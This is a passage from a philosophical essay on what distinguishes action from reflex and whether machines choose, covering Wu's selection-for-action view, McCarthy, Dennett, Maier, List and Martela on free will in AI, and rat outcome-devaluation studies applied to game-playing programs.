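Wu answers that the input to a reflex is not available for multiple responses. He could say that the felt puff is available for complaining and for turning the head, while a separate signal, available for nothing else, closes the eyelid. This distinction is reasonable, but it needs support from facts about how the signal travels, which counting the things the person could have done would not reveal. An engineer could also give a single signal two possible responses, for example by building a door that swings inwards or outwards at random when someone presses a button, but that door would be no closer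 to acting than one that always swings inwards.

### The attention that does the selecting

Wu holds that a person who sees two balls and kicks the football attends to the football, and that her attention connects seeing it to kicking it. Henry's dilemma applies to this act of attending. If attending is an action, a regress begins, and if it is a reflex, the agent has not solved the Selection Problem herself.

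Wu replies that attention is neither an action nor a reflex. When the person kicks the football, her attention to it is her seeing it, insofar as her seeing guides the kick. That state is part of the action, and a part of an action need not be an action itself, so no regress begins. It isn't a reflex because it is not a separate piece of behaviour. In *Movements of Mind. Post 2*, Wu says that attention is "not an extra ingredient". An agent who has inputs, possible responses and biases already has everything she needs to attend.

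Henry anticipates this reply and accepts that it escapes the dilemma, but thinks it does not easily explain cases in which someone simply decides to attend. A concertgoer may follow the oboe through a symphony without moving. Attending seems to be her whole action, so if attention is only ever the part of an action that guides a response, it is hard to say what the response is. Wu answers that the response is a change in how she perceives the oboe. Experiments on vision suggest something similar, since attending to an object can increase its apparent contrast.

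Henry objects that this turns attending into a means of sharpening perception, when attending is sometimes an end in itself. He also argues that it conflicts with biased competition theory, a leading theory of how the brain implements attention. Some visual neurons fire strongly for one stimulus and weakly for another. If both appear in the part of the visual field that such a neuron responds to, it fires at an intermediate rate. Once the subject attends to one of them, the neuron fires as if the other were absent. The theory holds that attention is the outcome of this competition between stimuli. On Henry's reading, attention therefore partly consists in the changed perception and cannot guide the change.

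Wu accepts biased competition theory but denies that it conflicts with his account. He suggests that selecting one object over others may come first and then guide a further change, such as perceiving the object's contrast more sharply. He also doubts that anyone could learn to attend without some output to track their success. Neither side has settled how to describe the concertgoer, but the disagreement doesn't bring back the regress, since both accept that some attention is not an action.

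The view that acting is selecting among options leaves open what the agent contributes. In Wu's account, the agent contributes mostly through her intention, which biases the outcome. Henry thinks this is progress, though he worries that it may just move the mystery from attention to intention. Wu tries to make intention less mysterious by identifying it with the central executive, the component of working memory that psychologists credit with directing attention. Taylor points out that the central executive is the least understood component of working memory, and that explaining selection by an inner executive can sound like putting a little person in the head to do the selecting.

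Peacocke finds another regress. In Wu's account, forming an intention solves one Selection Problem, and acting on it requires solving further ones about how to carry it out. If each of those also required an intention, no intention would ever lead to movement. The theory of automaticity suggests a way to stop the regress. Once someone intends to kick the football with her left leg, her motor system can set the angle and speed of the kick without any further intention. But then the regress ends in selections she did not intend, and Wu needs some other reason to regard them as hers.

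### Acting with only one option

Peacocke also denies that selection is necessary for action, because she holds that causes necessitate some intentional actions. Suppose a father sees his small daughter fall into a pond, and his love for her and everything else about him at that moment mean that he could not fail to go in after her. He goes in intentionally. If step 2 of Wu's argument is true, his plunge is a reflex like the knee jerk, which is hard to believe because he goes in to save her.

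Wu could broaden his notion of a possible action. He describes a behavioural space as a complex disposition, and one could say that the father has other options as long as he would have taken them if his intentions had been different. Action would then not depend on whether the laws of nature allow more than one future. But this is hard to reconcile with what Wu told Henry about behaviour that the laws necessitate. It would also make it easy for machines to qualify as having options, since a search program would make different moves if an engineer reversed its scoring.

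A much older example comes from John Locke's *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. People carry a sleeping man into a room with someone he longs to see and lock the door. He wakes, is delighted with the company and stays. Locke says the man stays voluntarily, because he prefers staying to leaving, although he is not at liberty to leave. Locke concluded that the opposite of "voluntary" is "involuntary", and that an act can be voluntary even if it is necessary.

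The example shows that someone can voluntarily bring about a result he could not have avoided. It is less damaging to Wu than it first appears, because the man still has a rich behavioural space. He could try the door or shout for help, and Wu counts holding the body still as a response, so staying in his chair can be one of the things the man selects. The case is even easier for McGinn to explain if the man believes the door is open, because leaving is then an alternative he considers and rejects, although it is not causally open to him. The case would be a real problem for Wu only if Locke's captors took away the man's ability even to try to leave. But if they did so by paralysing him, it would be doubtful whether he was still *doing* anything by remaining in the room.

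Chess provides a similar case. Suppose White has only a king, on a1. Black's rook on a8 gives check along the edge of the board, and Black's king on c3 guards b2. White's only legal move is to b1. A player who picks up her king and puts it there has plainly acted, so acting does not require more than one legal move. But like Locke's man, she had alternatives, since she could have resigned, let her time run out or made an illegal move.

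Wu's 2014 book *Attention* seems to allow for such cases. According to *A dilemma for 'selection-for-action'*, he accepts that a behavioural space may contain just one input and one response, provided that the action "need not be done". The forced move qualifies because the player could have refused to make it. This replaces the requirement of several options with the weaker requirement that the agent could have refrained, which is close to Aristotle's idea that a voluntary act is in a person's power to do or not to do. The weaker requirement still excludes the father at the pond, who could not have refrained.

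A chess program that can output only legal moves has fewer options than a human player, who can also resign or cheat. If acting requires an alternative at the moment of action, the program might act on move 30, fail to act on move 31 because only one move is legal, and act again on move 32, all while running the same code. This strange result suggests that, if options matter at all, the requirement is a general ability to choose among several, which a system can have even when the position leaves it only one.

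### Would a lookup table act?

In the noughts-and-crosses table, each board has exactly one reply. Wu says that a reflex takes no path through a behavioural space because its input is not available for multiple responses, and the same is true of every row in the table. The table also has no bias towards the centre over the corners, though the programmer may have had one when filling in the entry.

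An engineer could change this by listing several good replies for each board and adding a switch between aggressive and cautious play. One input could then lead to several responses, and the switch's position would give one of them priority and explain the result. This has the structure of a solved Selection Problem, and Wu says that whether something is an action depends more on whether it has that structure than on how it is implemented.

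Wu could still deny that the table acts, because he requires the selection to be the subject's own. He defends this requirement with the example of a woman reaching for a glass. Her visual system has to pick out the glass's exact size and position, in more detail than her intention specifies. If a subpersonal mechanism (a part of her, not the woman herself) did this without her thereby perceiving the glass, something other than her own perception would guide her hand, and Wu thinks she would no longer be in control or acting. Since she obviously is acting, he concludes that what the mechanism selects must also count as her selection. For the same reason, he treats the automatic details of an action as the agent's own.

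The argument works for the woman because nobody doubts that she perceives things and acts. We can't assume the same of the table. Its look-up routine registers the board, but this counts as perceiving the board only if the table, or the machine that runs it, is a subject, and nothing about its rows or its switch suggests that it is. On Wu's account, then, the table does not act, however many replies it has for each board. A search program fits the structure much better, since it models several moves and its scoring prioritizes one. But for Wu to count its selection as an action, it too would have to be a subject with states such as perceptions.

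Wu's account therefore excludes these machines mainly because it requires a subject, but Shepherd advises philosophers not to rely on the distinction between what a person does and what her subpersonal parts do. He points out that the sciences of working memory and cognitive control study both kinds of operation, including task switching, which people can do intentionally. Without the distinction, Wu would need another way to explain why a person who kicks one of two balls is acting and a machine that sorts gum balls is not.

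## The view that a system chooses if choice best explains what it does

People explain a kick by what the kicker wanted and believed, but the sizes of the balls and holes are enough to explain what a gum-ball sorter does. Several philosophers therefore hold that a system chooses among options if the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as choosing. They can exclude the sorter without relying on Wu's distinction between a person and her subpersonal parts, because treating the sorter as choosing adds nothing to the explanation of its behaviour.

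Most of this literature is about free will, usually in a modest sense, roughly the capacity to face several options and act on a choice among them. Writers disagree about what shows that a system has this capacity. John McCarthy's account depends more on how a system works inside than on how anyone explains it, and is the easiest to state exactly.

### McCarthy's two stages

The computer scientist John McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, divides a choice into two stages. The agent first computes the actions it could take and the consequences of each. Then it decides which consequences it prefers and acts accordingly. For two actions, *a*₁ and *a*₂, in a situation *s*, the rule is roughly:

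Choose(*a*₁, *a*₂, *s*) = *a*₁ if the agent prefers Result(*a*₁, *s*) to Result(*a*₂, *s*), and otherwise *a*₂

Result(*a*, *s*) is the situation that the agent expects action *a* to produce. McCarthy's example is "greedy John", who can do one thing that would leave him with $2 million or another that would leave him with $1 million. John prefers any situation in which he is richer, so he will do the first.

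The first stage leaves open what John will do, because it gives the outcome of each action without ranking them. His preference then settles the matter. If John is deterministic, he has two represented options and one causally open option, and McCarthy thinks that this is enough for free will of a simple kind. (Readers whose philosophy forbids calling it free will may call it "imitation free will".)

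In McCarthy's view, chess programs meet this standard because they compare the consequences of different moves, but almost all other programs fail it. He thinks the usual noughts and crosses program has simple free will because it weighs its moves, while a program that looks up each position in a table lacks it, even if the two always play the same. Ken Thompson's programs for chess endings with five or fewer pieces also lack it, since they use tables. McCarthy therefore disagrees with anyone who judges choice by behaviour alone.

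He attributes choice to animals much less readily. He suspects that a frog flicking its tongue at a fly is reacting directly to what it sees, not comparing a future in which it gets the fly with one in which it doesn't. He says the same of nearly all animal behaviour and much human behaviour, since with practice an automatic response often replaces the comparison of consequences.

McCarthy proposed an experiment to find out whether apes are an exception. An ape moves a lever left or right to push a prize off a shelf, and a baffle then deflects the prize either to the ape or to a rival. With a single baffle, the ape could learn which way to push for each setting, so McCarthy suggests using six, which have 2⁶ = 64 possible settings. If the ape practises on 32 of them and then succeeds on the other 32 without further trial and error, McCarthy thinks we could reasonably conclude that it can predict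 where the prize will bounce. Success would show that the ape hadn't just memorised a list, but it would be weaker evidence of foresight, since the ape might have learned a general rule about the baffles during practice.

McCarthy's theory implies that a chess program makes a kind of choice that a dog probably doesn't. This isn't necessarily a flaw, because McCarthy still describes what animals do as action. His theory is closer to an account of Aristotle's "choice", which animals also lack, than to an account of voluntary action. It gives a clear reason to say that a searching program chooses in one sense, but leaves open whether the program acts.

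### What a deterministic machine could have done

McCarthy also needs to explain how John *can* take the $1 million if it was always certain that he wouldn't. An earlier paper, McCarthy (2000), defines what one part of a larger system can do. In the definition, an experimenter disconnects the part's outputs and sends signals in their place. The part can bring about a result if some sequence of these signals would bring it about.

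He illustrates this with three connected devices that all start in state 0. At each tick, device 2 adds to its own state the number that device 1 sends and twice the number that device 3 sends. Device 1 sends a 2 at the first tick and a 1 at every later tick, and device 3 always sends 0. Device 2 therefore jumps from 0 to 2 and is never in state 1. Yet device 1 *can* put it in state 1, because sending a 1 at the first tick would do so. Device 3 cannot, because device 1 sends a 2 at the first tick and device 3 can only add to that. McCarthy describes device 1's position as "I can, but I won't," a phrase he credits to Sarah McCarthy, aged four.

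In this sense, what a part can do depends on its place in the system, not on what is inside it. The noughts-and-crosses table can open in a corner, since that output would put a cross there. What a part can do also depends on where the experimenter breaks the connection. If she takes over a man's joints, he can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would get him across. If she takes over only the nerve signals to his muscles, he can't jump over the building but can ride a unicycle, even if he has never learned. McCarthy thinks each of these senses of "can" is useful. He ascribes "a little free will" to a chess program because it also considers alternatives.

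Christopher Taylor and Dennett (2010), in *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?*, defend a similar idea by analysing ordinary speech. Their example is the philosopher John Austin, who misses a short putt and insists that he could have holed it in exactly the same conditions. They take "Austin could have holed it" to mean that he holes it in at least one of a set of possible worlds much like ours. The set shouldn't be so wide that it includes worlds in which a hopeless golfer has had years of lessons, because then even he could have holed the putt. But they see no good reason to limit it to worlds identical to ours until the moment of the putt.

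Taylor and Dennett compare a deterministic universe to a computer playing chess, in a passage that Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?* quotes. The computer's "random" numbers come from a fixed procedure, so it plays the same series of games whenever someone restarts it from cold. Suppose it uses these numbers to decide between moves it scores as nearly equal. In one game castling is legal, but the computer pushes a pawn instead and loses. If a slightly different number would have made it castle, then on Taylor and Dennett's analysis it could have castled. A program whose author forgot to include castling could not have, unless the set of possible worlds considered also contains worlds with a different program. This distinction would help an engineer work out what went wrong, although each program had only one causally open move.

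Information Philosopher objects that, on this view, "could have done otherwise" means only that the agent would have done otherwise if the past had been slightly different. The program could not have castled with everything exactly as it was. Taylor and Dennett anticipate this objection, arguing that true randomness would add no possibilities worth having.

That reply doesn't defeat the main opposing argument, the Consequence Argument. If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature together necessitate everything anyone does. Nobody has any say over the distant past or the laws, so nobody has any say over what they necessitate. Taylor and Dennett claim that the argument relies on an invalid rule of inference. Gustafsson (2020) replies in *Dennett and Taylor’s Alleged Refutation of the Consequence Argument* that their criticism fails against a better and more standard version.

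Even if Taylor and Dennett are right about "could have", their analysis doesn't separate actions from reflexes. If the doctor's hammer had landed slightly to one side, the patient's leg would have stayed still. So the leg could have stayed still in the same sense that the program could have castled.

Dennett's talk of avoiding things has the same limitation. Steward (2006) explains in *Determinism and Inevitability* that Dennett tries to show that determinism need not make everything inevitable. McCarthy imagines a species that evolves a blink reflex and can then avoid many eye injuries. The blink involves no free will in McCarthy's sense, and he reports that Dennett agreed that it involves no significant free will in Dennett's sense either. McCarthy would treat the case differently if an animal weighed the danger to its eyes before entering some bushes, because it would have compared two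 courses of action.

### Useful descriptions and true ones

Dennett's account of agency relies more on how we can predict a system than on what it could have done. In his terms, we take the *intentional stance* towards a system when we predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Someone playing against a chess computer does this when she expects it to defend its queen because it "wants" to keep the piece. In theory she could predict its moves by tracing the currents through its circuits, but that would take far longer than the game. Dennett counts anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance as an intentional system.

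Under this test, the number of options matters indirectly. Saying that the leg wants to swing doesn't help us predict the knee jerk, because we can already predict it from the tap. A chess program faces a huge range of positions, each with many legal moves, and an opponent who assumes it aims to win can narrow down its likely moves in each one. The more varied the situations and responses, the more work such an assumption can save in predicting what a system does.

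But the test doesn't distinguish a lookup table from a search program. If both play perfect noughts and crosses, an opponent can predict them equally well by assuming that they want to win and know the rules. Dennett could reply that the game is too small to allow voluminous predictions, but that wouldn't exclude the much larger table for a chess ending. McCarthy can exclude both tables because he considers how a system works internally.

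Dennett does not regard every intentional system as free. In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (2019), he describes free will as a powerful but vulnerable ability to control oneself, which depends on neither determinism nor indeterminism. He writes in *Freedom Evolves* that human freedom exists in only one species (quoted in Reason's *Pulling Our Own Strings*). According to McCarthy, Dennett also thinks that free will requires complexity. McCarthy disagrees and suggests that greedy John may be about as simple as a system with free will can be.

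The philosopher John Maier (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Free Will*, thinks the useful description may still be false. We can usefully describe a marionette as deciding to wave, but it decides nothing. Maier borrows his own definition from decision theory. An agent is in a *choice situation* when it faces several options and must choose among them, and it has free will if it regularly faces such situations and its choices are effective. A dolphin with several routes to the same place meets the definition, because which one it takes is up to the dolphin. A rolling rock might also follow many paths, but outside forces settle which. (Maier takes this contrast from Helen Steward, who holds that agents settle what happens.)

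Maier thinks a sufficiently sophisticated AI system plausibly meets the definition too. His example is AlphaZero, a Google program that plays chess, Go and other games. When Maier plays chess, he has several possible moves, considers them as best he can and picks one, and AlphaZero appears to do the same. He accepts that further facts could overturn this evidence, as they could our evidence about dolphins, and he looks for such facts. Being made of silicon doesn't seem relevant to him, nor does lacking a body when the choice is which answer to give.

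Maier takes more seriously the objection that a programmed system has no options. He accepts it for a pocket calculator, which runs a simple algorithm and isn't free to answer anything but 8 to "4 + 4". But AlphaZero relies largely on neural networks that have derived patterns from huge amounts of data, and he finds nothing in it that corresponds to the calculator's algorithm. If "programmed" is broad enough to cover AlphaZero, he says, it probably covers people too.

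Maier is right that a description can be useful and false, but his evidence doesn't always reveal when it is. He admits that some video-game characters may have only one possible act while appearing to have many. The noughts-and-crosses table is another such case, and only its workings give it away. What Maier says about AlphaZero's workings shows that it is unlike a calculator, which is not yet to show that it compares moves. (It does search, as it happens.)

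He also mentions that AlphaZero may respond differently to the same opening in different games, whereas a calculator always gives the same answer. But variation is a poor guide to choice, because a good player takes a checkmate every time she sees one and still chooses the move.

### List's three conditions

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, combines Dennett's method with Maier's demand for truth. On Christian List's account, a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

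- **Intentional agency:** it can pursue goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it has different courses of action to choose from.
- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires or intentions make the difference to what it does.

List explains causal control with a committee vote. His intention to vote "yes" is the difference-making cause of his raised arm if, in similar circumstances, he would have raised it with that intention but not without it. The precise state of his neurons is not such a cause, because he would still have raised his arm if a few of them had fired differently. In a knee-jerk reflex, the patient's intentions make no difference to whether the leg moves.

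List judges whether a system meets the three conditions by considering whether we have good explanatory reasons to view it as meeting them. In an earlier draft, List (2024) set a higher standard, requiring this view to be "explanatorily indispensable". In both versions, a good explanation is evidence that something is an agent but doesn't *make* it one. List compares it to a driving licence, which is evidence that someone can drive but isn't what her ability consists in. Physicists likewise take the success of explanations that mention gravity as evidence that gravity exists.

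List insists on alternative possibilities, which Dennett drops in some of his writings. Dennett's example was Martin Luther, who reportedly refused to renounce his criticism of the Church with the words "Here I stand; I can do no other." Dennett considered this a free act even if Luther could not have acted otherwise. List replies that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was unwilling to do. List could say much the same of the father who goes into the pond after his daughter.

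### Options at the level of the agent

List thinks that even deterministic machines can have alternatives, so his claim that Luther had a real alternative has to be consistent with determinism. He argues that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system. A computer's micro-state includes every binary operation in its circuits. Its macro-state, if it is an agent, includes only things like its beliefs and goals. Many micro-states can realise the same macro-state. An action is possible for the agent if it is compatible with the macro-state, even if the micro-state rules it out.

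Suppose, for example, that a chess program rates two opening moves as equal best and breaks the tie by the last digit of its internal clock. It advances the king's pawn if the digit is even and the queen's pawn if it is odd. Ten micro-states, one for each digit, then realise the single macro-state of rating both moves equal best.

| Description of the program | Moves compatible with it |
|---|---|
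| Rates both moves equal best; last digit is 4 | King's pawn |
| Rates both moves equal best; last digit is 7 | Queen's pawn |
| Rates both moves equal best | King's pawn or queen's pawn |

The program has only one causally open option given its complete state, but two possible moves given only its macro-state. List says that the best macro-level explanation of a system may therefore be indeterministic even if every underlying process is deterministic.

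This point about levels is sound, but it doesn't distinguish agents from other systems. As List says, it holds for any system we can describe at different levels. A description of a coin toss that leaves out the exact force of the thumb is compatible with both heads and tails, but the coin doesn't choose. So the agential sense of possibility matters only if we have a separate reason to describe the system as an agent.

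Another difficulty arises when a program rates one move far above the rest and always plays the move it rates highest. If its macro-state includes both facts, that state seems to leave only one move possible. List discusses a similar case from his own life. He dislikes alcohol, so his friends can predict that he will order a soft drink, but he maintains that he still faces a choice each time he enters a restaurant.

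His reason is that explanations in terms of beliefs and desires presuppose alternatives. A political scientist who explains a vote assumes that the voter had several parties to choose from, evaluated them and picked one on that basis. Similarly, an investigator who asks why a self-driving car failed to stop at a junction wants to know why it drove on *instead of* stopping. But this kind of explanation seems to work for greedy John too, and it needs only the two results that he compares. It is not obvious that the options have to be real as well as represented for the explanation to succeed.

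### Agents built on language models

List sets out a framework and doesn't try to settle whether any current system has free will. In *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025), Frank Martela, a Finnish philosopher and psychology researcher, argues that agents built on large language models already have "functional free will". He means systems that combine such a model with memory, planning and the means to carry out plans, so that they set themselves goals, break them down into steps and adjust their tactics in response to feedback.

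Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* describes two cases to which Martela applies the same three conditions. One is Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and the other is the "Spitenik", a fictional killer drone with the cognitive abilities of today's uncrewed aircraft. He finds that both seem to meet all three conditions. ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?* explains that, under his second condition, a system can have alternatives without escaping causality, but it needs internal mechanisms such as deliberation and foresight that give it several real options. This brings him closer to McCarthy than to the coarse descriptions in List's account of possibility.

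The drone can only illustrate the argument, since nobody has built it. The case for Voyager depends largely on whether its language model has anything like beliefs. List reports the objection that these models merely produce statistically likely text, and that they may contradict themselves when a user rephrases a question. In reply, he cites Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that accurate internal beliefs might help a model predict text, so whether it has them is largely an empirical matter. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual units in language models that reliably encode where places are and when events happened. Their finding supports the claim that the models represent the world, but it does not show that they have goals, which intentional agency also requires.

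List agrees with most of Martela's approach but rejects his distinction between functional and physical free will. For List, free will exists only at the level of agents, so there is no physical kind. He thinks the label "functional" wrongly suggests a lesser version of physical free will.

Another objection is that many of these systems are like reflexes because they do nothing until a person prompts them, just as the leg doesn't kick until the hammer taps it and a chess program waits for its opponent to move. The philosopher Sven Nyholm concludes that we should see such machines as partners in collaborations that people start and supervise. List replies that a system can be an agent while it is choosing, even if it is dormant the rest of the time, like a hibernating animal. That seems right, since a human chess player also has to wait for her opponent, so whether a system is an agent depends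 on what happens between the prompt and the response.

### Does understanding the mechanism remove the choice?

The four accounts judge chess programs and animals quite differently:

| Account | What it requires | Chess programs | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy | Computing the results of several actions and doing the preferred one | Yes, if they search | Almost none, perhaps apes |
| Dennett's intentional stance | Being usefully predictable from beliefs and desires | Yes | Many |
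| Maier | Really facing options and choosing effectively | AlphaZero, plausibly | Dolphins, chimpanzees, pigs and dogs |
| List | Good explanatory reasons to see an agent with alternatives and control | Not a simple optimising program | Plausibly great apes |

List considers a chess computer that scores every legal move with a formula, called an objective function, and makes the move with the highest score. We can describe the computer as choosing among moves, but he points out that we can also describe it as a system whose states are board positions, with a fixed rule that takes each position to the next. The second description includes no choice or alternatives and seems to explain the machine's behaviour equally well. He concludes that we should ascribe free will to a system only if viewing it as a chooser is "explanatorily clearly superior", which it isn't for the chess computer or a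 thermostat.

For the noughts-and-crosses table, the rival description is easy to give because it is just the 2,423 entries. For chess, nobody could write out the rule position by position. In practice we would have to define it as "make the move that scores highest", and List concedes in a footnote that this may not remove the language of choice. His verdict can survive this concession, because mentioning a score does not commit us to an agent. A soap film on a wire frame settles into a shape with the least area of those nearby, and physicists can describe it as minimising a quantity without anyone supposing that it prefers small areas. But unlike the film, the chess computer also scores the moves it rejects, and this difference matters to McCarthy.

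List's condition of causal control also supports the view that the chess computer chooses. Reversing the computer's scoring would change its moves in many positions, so its objective function makes the same kind of difference to its moves as List's intention makes to the movement of his arm. But a thermostat's dial makes the same kind of difference to the heating. List can avoid calling the thermostat an agent only by denying that its setting is a desire, and he would then have to deny that the computer's objective function is one.

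The conclusion about chess may suggest that a machine stops being an agent once someone understands it. McCarthy imagines superhuman Martians who can work out a chess program's next move by following the electronics, and presumably they could do the same with a person's neurons. If agency depended only on whether an observer needs to mention beliefs and desires, people would be agents to one another but not to the Martians.

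List can resist this in two ways. First, he can say that the explanatory test only supplies evidence of agency, so a system that really was an agent would remain one after engineers had traced every circuit. Second, he can argue that a complete physical account can leave something out. The Martians could calculate that List's arm will rise, but unless they also had the idea of voting "yes", they wouldn't see why he would have said "aye" if the chair had asked for a spoken vote. The same reasoning answers the charge that people are only neurons. Dennett remarks that a human being consists of some hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism, and discovering this has not made beliefs and desires less useful for explaining what people do.

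Understanding a mechanism should therefore count against agency only if it shows that a supposed belief, goal or comparison was never there. A noughts-and-crosses program that turns out to be a lookup table compared nothing, while the search program's code does contain a comparison. List's test is not sensitive enough to this difference, because it counts the availability of a simpler description against both programs.

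List's verdict on the chess computer doesn't strictly contradict Maier's on AlphaZero. List describes a deterministic optimiser with an explicit objective function, whereas Maier bases his verdict on AlphaZero's trained networks and its lack of any simple algorithm. List also allows that a system might be too complex for anyone to explain in practice without treating it as an agent, and AlphaZero might be such a system. Maier might group List's computer with the pocket calculator, since it too runs a straightforward algorithm.

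Maier and List disagree about the burden of proof. Maier accepts the appearance of choice until something defeats it, while List counts a system as a chooser only if no simpler explanation of its behavior works as well. If engineers found a short formula that predicted AlphaZero's moves without mentioning goals or options, List would have reason to class AlphaZero with the thermostat. Maier would first ask whether the formula showed that AlphaZero had never really had more than one move to choose from.

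## The view that action requires sensitivity to consequences

Experiments can sometimes show whether beliefs and desires explain what an animal does. In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson count behaviour as intentional action only if it depends on a belief about what the act causes and a desire for that result. Both requirements can be tested. If a rat presses a lever because it believes that pressing produces food, its behaviour should change when pressing stops producing food. If it presses because it wants the food, it should press less when it no longer wants the food.

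Some behaviour that looks purposeful fails the first test. Wayne Hershberger (1986) made a food bowl move away from chicks twice as fast as they ran towards it, and move towards them twice as fast as they backed away. The chicks could reach the food only by backing away, but they mostly kept chasing the bowl. The sight of the bowl seems to have triggered the running, regardless of its result.

### Making a rat's food unpleasant

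The second test is called outcome devaluation. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, taught hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind regardless of whether they pressed. The experimenters then used illness to give one group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and a control group an aversion to the free food. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again, but pressing no longer produced food.

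In both experiments, the rats that had developed an aversion to the food they used to earn pressed less than the control rats. Illness alone can't explain this, because the control rats had also developed an aversion, but to something else. A later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

The design depends on withholding the food in the final stage. If pressing had still produced food, the first group might have pressed less simply because each press now led to something nasty. Without food, a rat had to combine two things it had learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is now disgusting. A link between seeing the lever and pressing it includes neither fact, so that link alone would have made both groups press equally.

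### Habit

The rats that no longer wanted the food still pressed a little, and Dickinson later recalled that he and Adams suspected this was habit. Adams (1982) tested the effect of longer training in *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation*. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less after devaluation, but rats that had made 500 kept pressing even though they no longer wanted the food.

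Dickinson argued in 1985 that long training produces habits indirectly. A well-practised rat presses at a high, steady rate, so it no longer experiences what happens when it presses less. Even brief training tends to produce habits if pressing faster earns hardly any more food, as when the lever delivers food only after a certain time has passed. He concluded that "the same activity can be either an action or a habit", depending on the training.

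Having options during training can also affect how sensitive later choices are to their consequences. Klossek and colleagues (2011) taught young children two responses, each of which played a different video clip. One group could choose between the responses during training, while the other had only one available at a time, and both groups made each response equally often. The experimenters then showed the children one clip until they were tired of it, and let them all choose. Those who had trained with a choice mostly picked the response for the other clip, but the rest used both responses about equally.

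A habit resembles a reflex in that a situation triggers it whether or not the creature wants the result. But a rat that presses a lever out of habit does so only because pressing brought food in the past, whereas no history of rewards explains why a tapped knee jerks. Habit depends on past consequences, so it is a third category between reflex and goal-directed action.

Dickinson uses the word "action" only for goal-directed behaviour, which is narrower than ordinary usage. *The Problem of Action meets Habitual Processes*, a set of lecture notes, describes a cinema study in which people with a strong popcorn habit ate more than people with a weak one, even when the popcorn was stale and they disliked it. Eating popcorn is surely something a person does. The notes use such cases to argue against the theory that an event is an action only if an intention causes it in the right way.

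A defender could say that the habit came from an earlier intention. Someone who decides to get fit may exercise whenever her alarm rings, until she does so without thinking. According to the notes, though, many habits form without such a plan. A person may eat chocolate after dinner as a rare treat and end up with a habit she never wanted. The defender could instead limit the theory to intentional action, but then it would no longer explain how actions in general differ from things that merely happen to us. If eating stale popcorn is an action, a system that fails the devaluation test may still be acting, though not in pursuit of a result it currently wants.

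### Noughts and crosses with the goal reversed

A similar test for game programs is to change the goal of noughts and crosses so that three in a row loses. Suppose it is crosses' turn in this position:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | O | O | |
| Middle | X | X | |
| Bottom | O | X | |

Only the right-hand column is empty. If both sides play as well as possible from here, the results for crosses are:

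| Next cross | Three in a row wins | Three in a row loses |
|---|---|---|
| Top right | Draw | Loss |
| Middle right | Win | Loss |
| Bottom right | Loss | Draw |

Under the reversed goal, a cross in the middle right completes a row and loses. If crosses take the top right, noughts take the bottom right, leaving crosses only the middle right. If crosses take the bottom right, noughts can't take the top right without completing their own row. They take the middle right, and crosses can then fill the top right without losing.

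The lookup table's entry for this board is "middle right", so it loses the game. It will make the same mistake whenever this board comes up, until a programmer changes the entry.

For the reversed game, an engineer only has to change the search program's score for a row of crosses from 1 to −1, and its score for a row of noughts from −1 to 1. The program then works through the five ways the game could continue and plays the bottom right, even if it has never played the reversed game before.

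The third program is a neural network that learned by playing many games under the ordinary rules, receiving a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It estimates the value of each empty square and plays the one with the highest value. On this board it might rate the top right at 0, the middle right at 0.9 and the bottom right at −0.9. When the goal changes, these estimates stay the same, so the network still plays the middle right. In this respect it is like a rat that has made 500 rewarded presses. If its engineers resume training with the new rewards, it will improve, but only after losing some games.

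The network does compare three options, in the sense that it gives each a value. This doesn't make it sensitive to the new goal, because the values summarise what used to happen and nothing in the calculation refers to what counts as winning now. (Some trained networks may look ahead internally, so only a test would show how a particular one behaves.)

An engineer could try to fix the network by reversing its estimates. The network would then choose the bottom right, but it would rate that move as a win when it only leads to a draw. In other positions, two moves that both lose the ordinary game can have opposite results in the reversed one, but the reversed estimates would rate them the same. The search program avoids the problem because it recalculates the results for the reversed game.

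### Is a goal setting like an appetite?

Like the rats, the search program changes its behavior immediately, but it does so because an engineer edited its goal. The rats ate the food, became ill, and used what they had learned about it when they were back at the lever. Changing the program's score is more like operating on a rat's brain to remove its appetite. The operation might show that appetite had been driving the lever pressing, but not that the rat could revise its own preferences.

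Responding to a new setting is also too easy a test, since a thermostat does it whenever someone turns the dial. But if someone rewired the thermostat so that its "heat" signal switched on an air conditioner, it would go on cooling a cold room. It passes a crude version of the test for desire but fails the test for belief. The search program has a model of what its moves do, but it would fail the test for belief too. If someone crossed its wires so that "top right" put a cross in the bottom right, it would go on using the old model until an engineer corrected it.

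The philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes a type of program that is more comparable to the rats. The R-Max algorithm keeps one table of the state predicted to follow each action and another of the reward predicted in each state. It looks ahead a fixed number of steps and takes the action that begins the sequence with the highest predicted reward. These tables describe the world, whereas the noughts-and-crosses table only lists moves.

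Suppose a program of this kind learned the ordinary game and kept its tables up to date. Engineers could show it the finished board that a cross in the middle right would produce, together with a penalty. It would lower its estimate for that board, and the next time it reached the position above, it would avoid the middle right without ever having lost by playing there. This is very close to what the rats did, since the program would learn the new value from experience and combine it with separate information about what its move produces.

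### Learning as a condition of agency

Butlin holds that the way something learned makes it an agent, whether or not it can respond at once to a new goal. He is interested in minimal agency, the most basic difference between agents and everything else. He starts from Fred Dretske's view that action is behaviour governed by thought. A bird learns to peck at red pellets because a state of its visual system correlates with red pellets, and this correlation helps explain why the bird comes to peck when it is in that state. Dretske therefore counts the pecking as an action.

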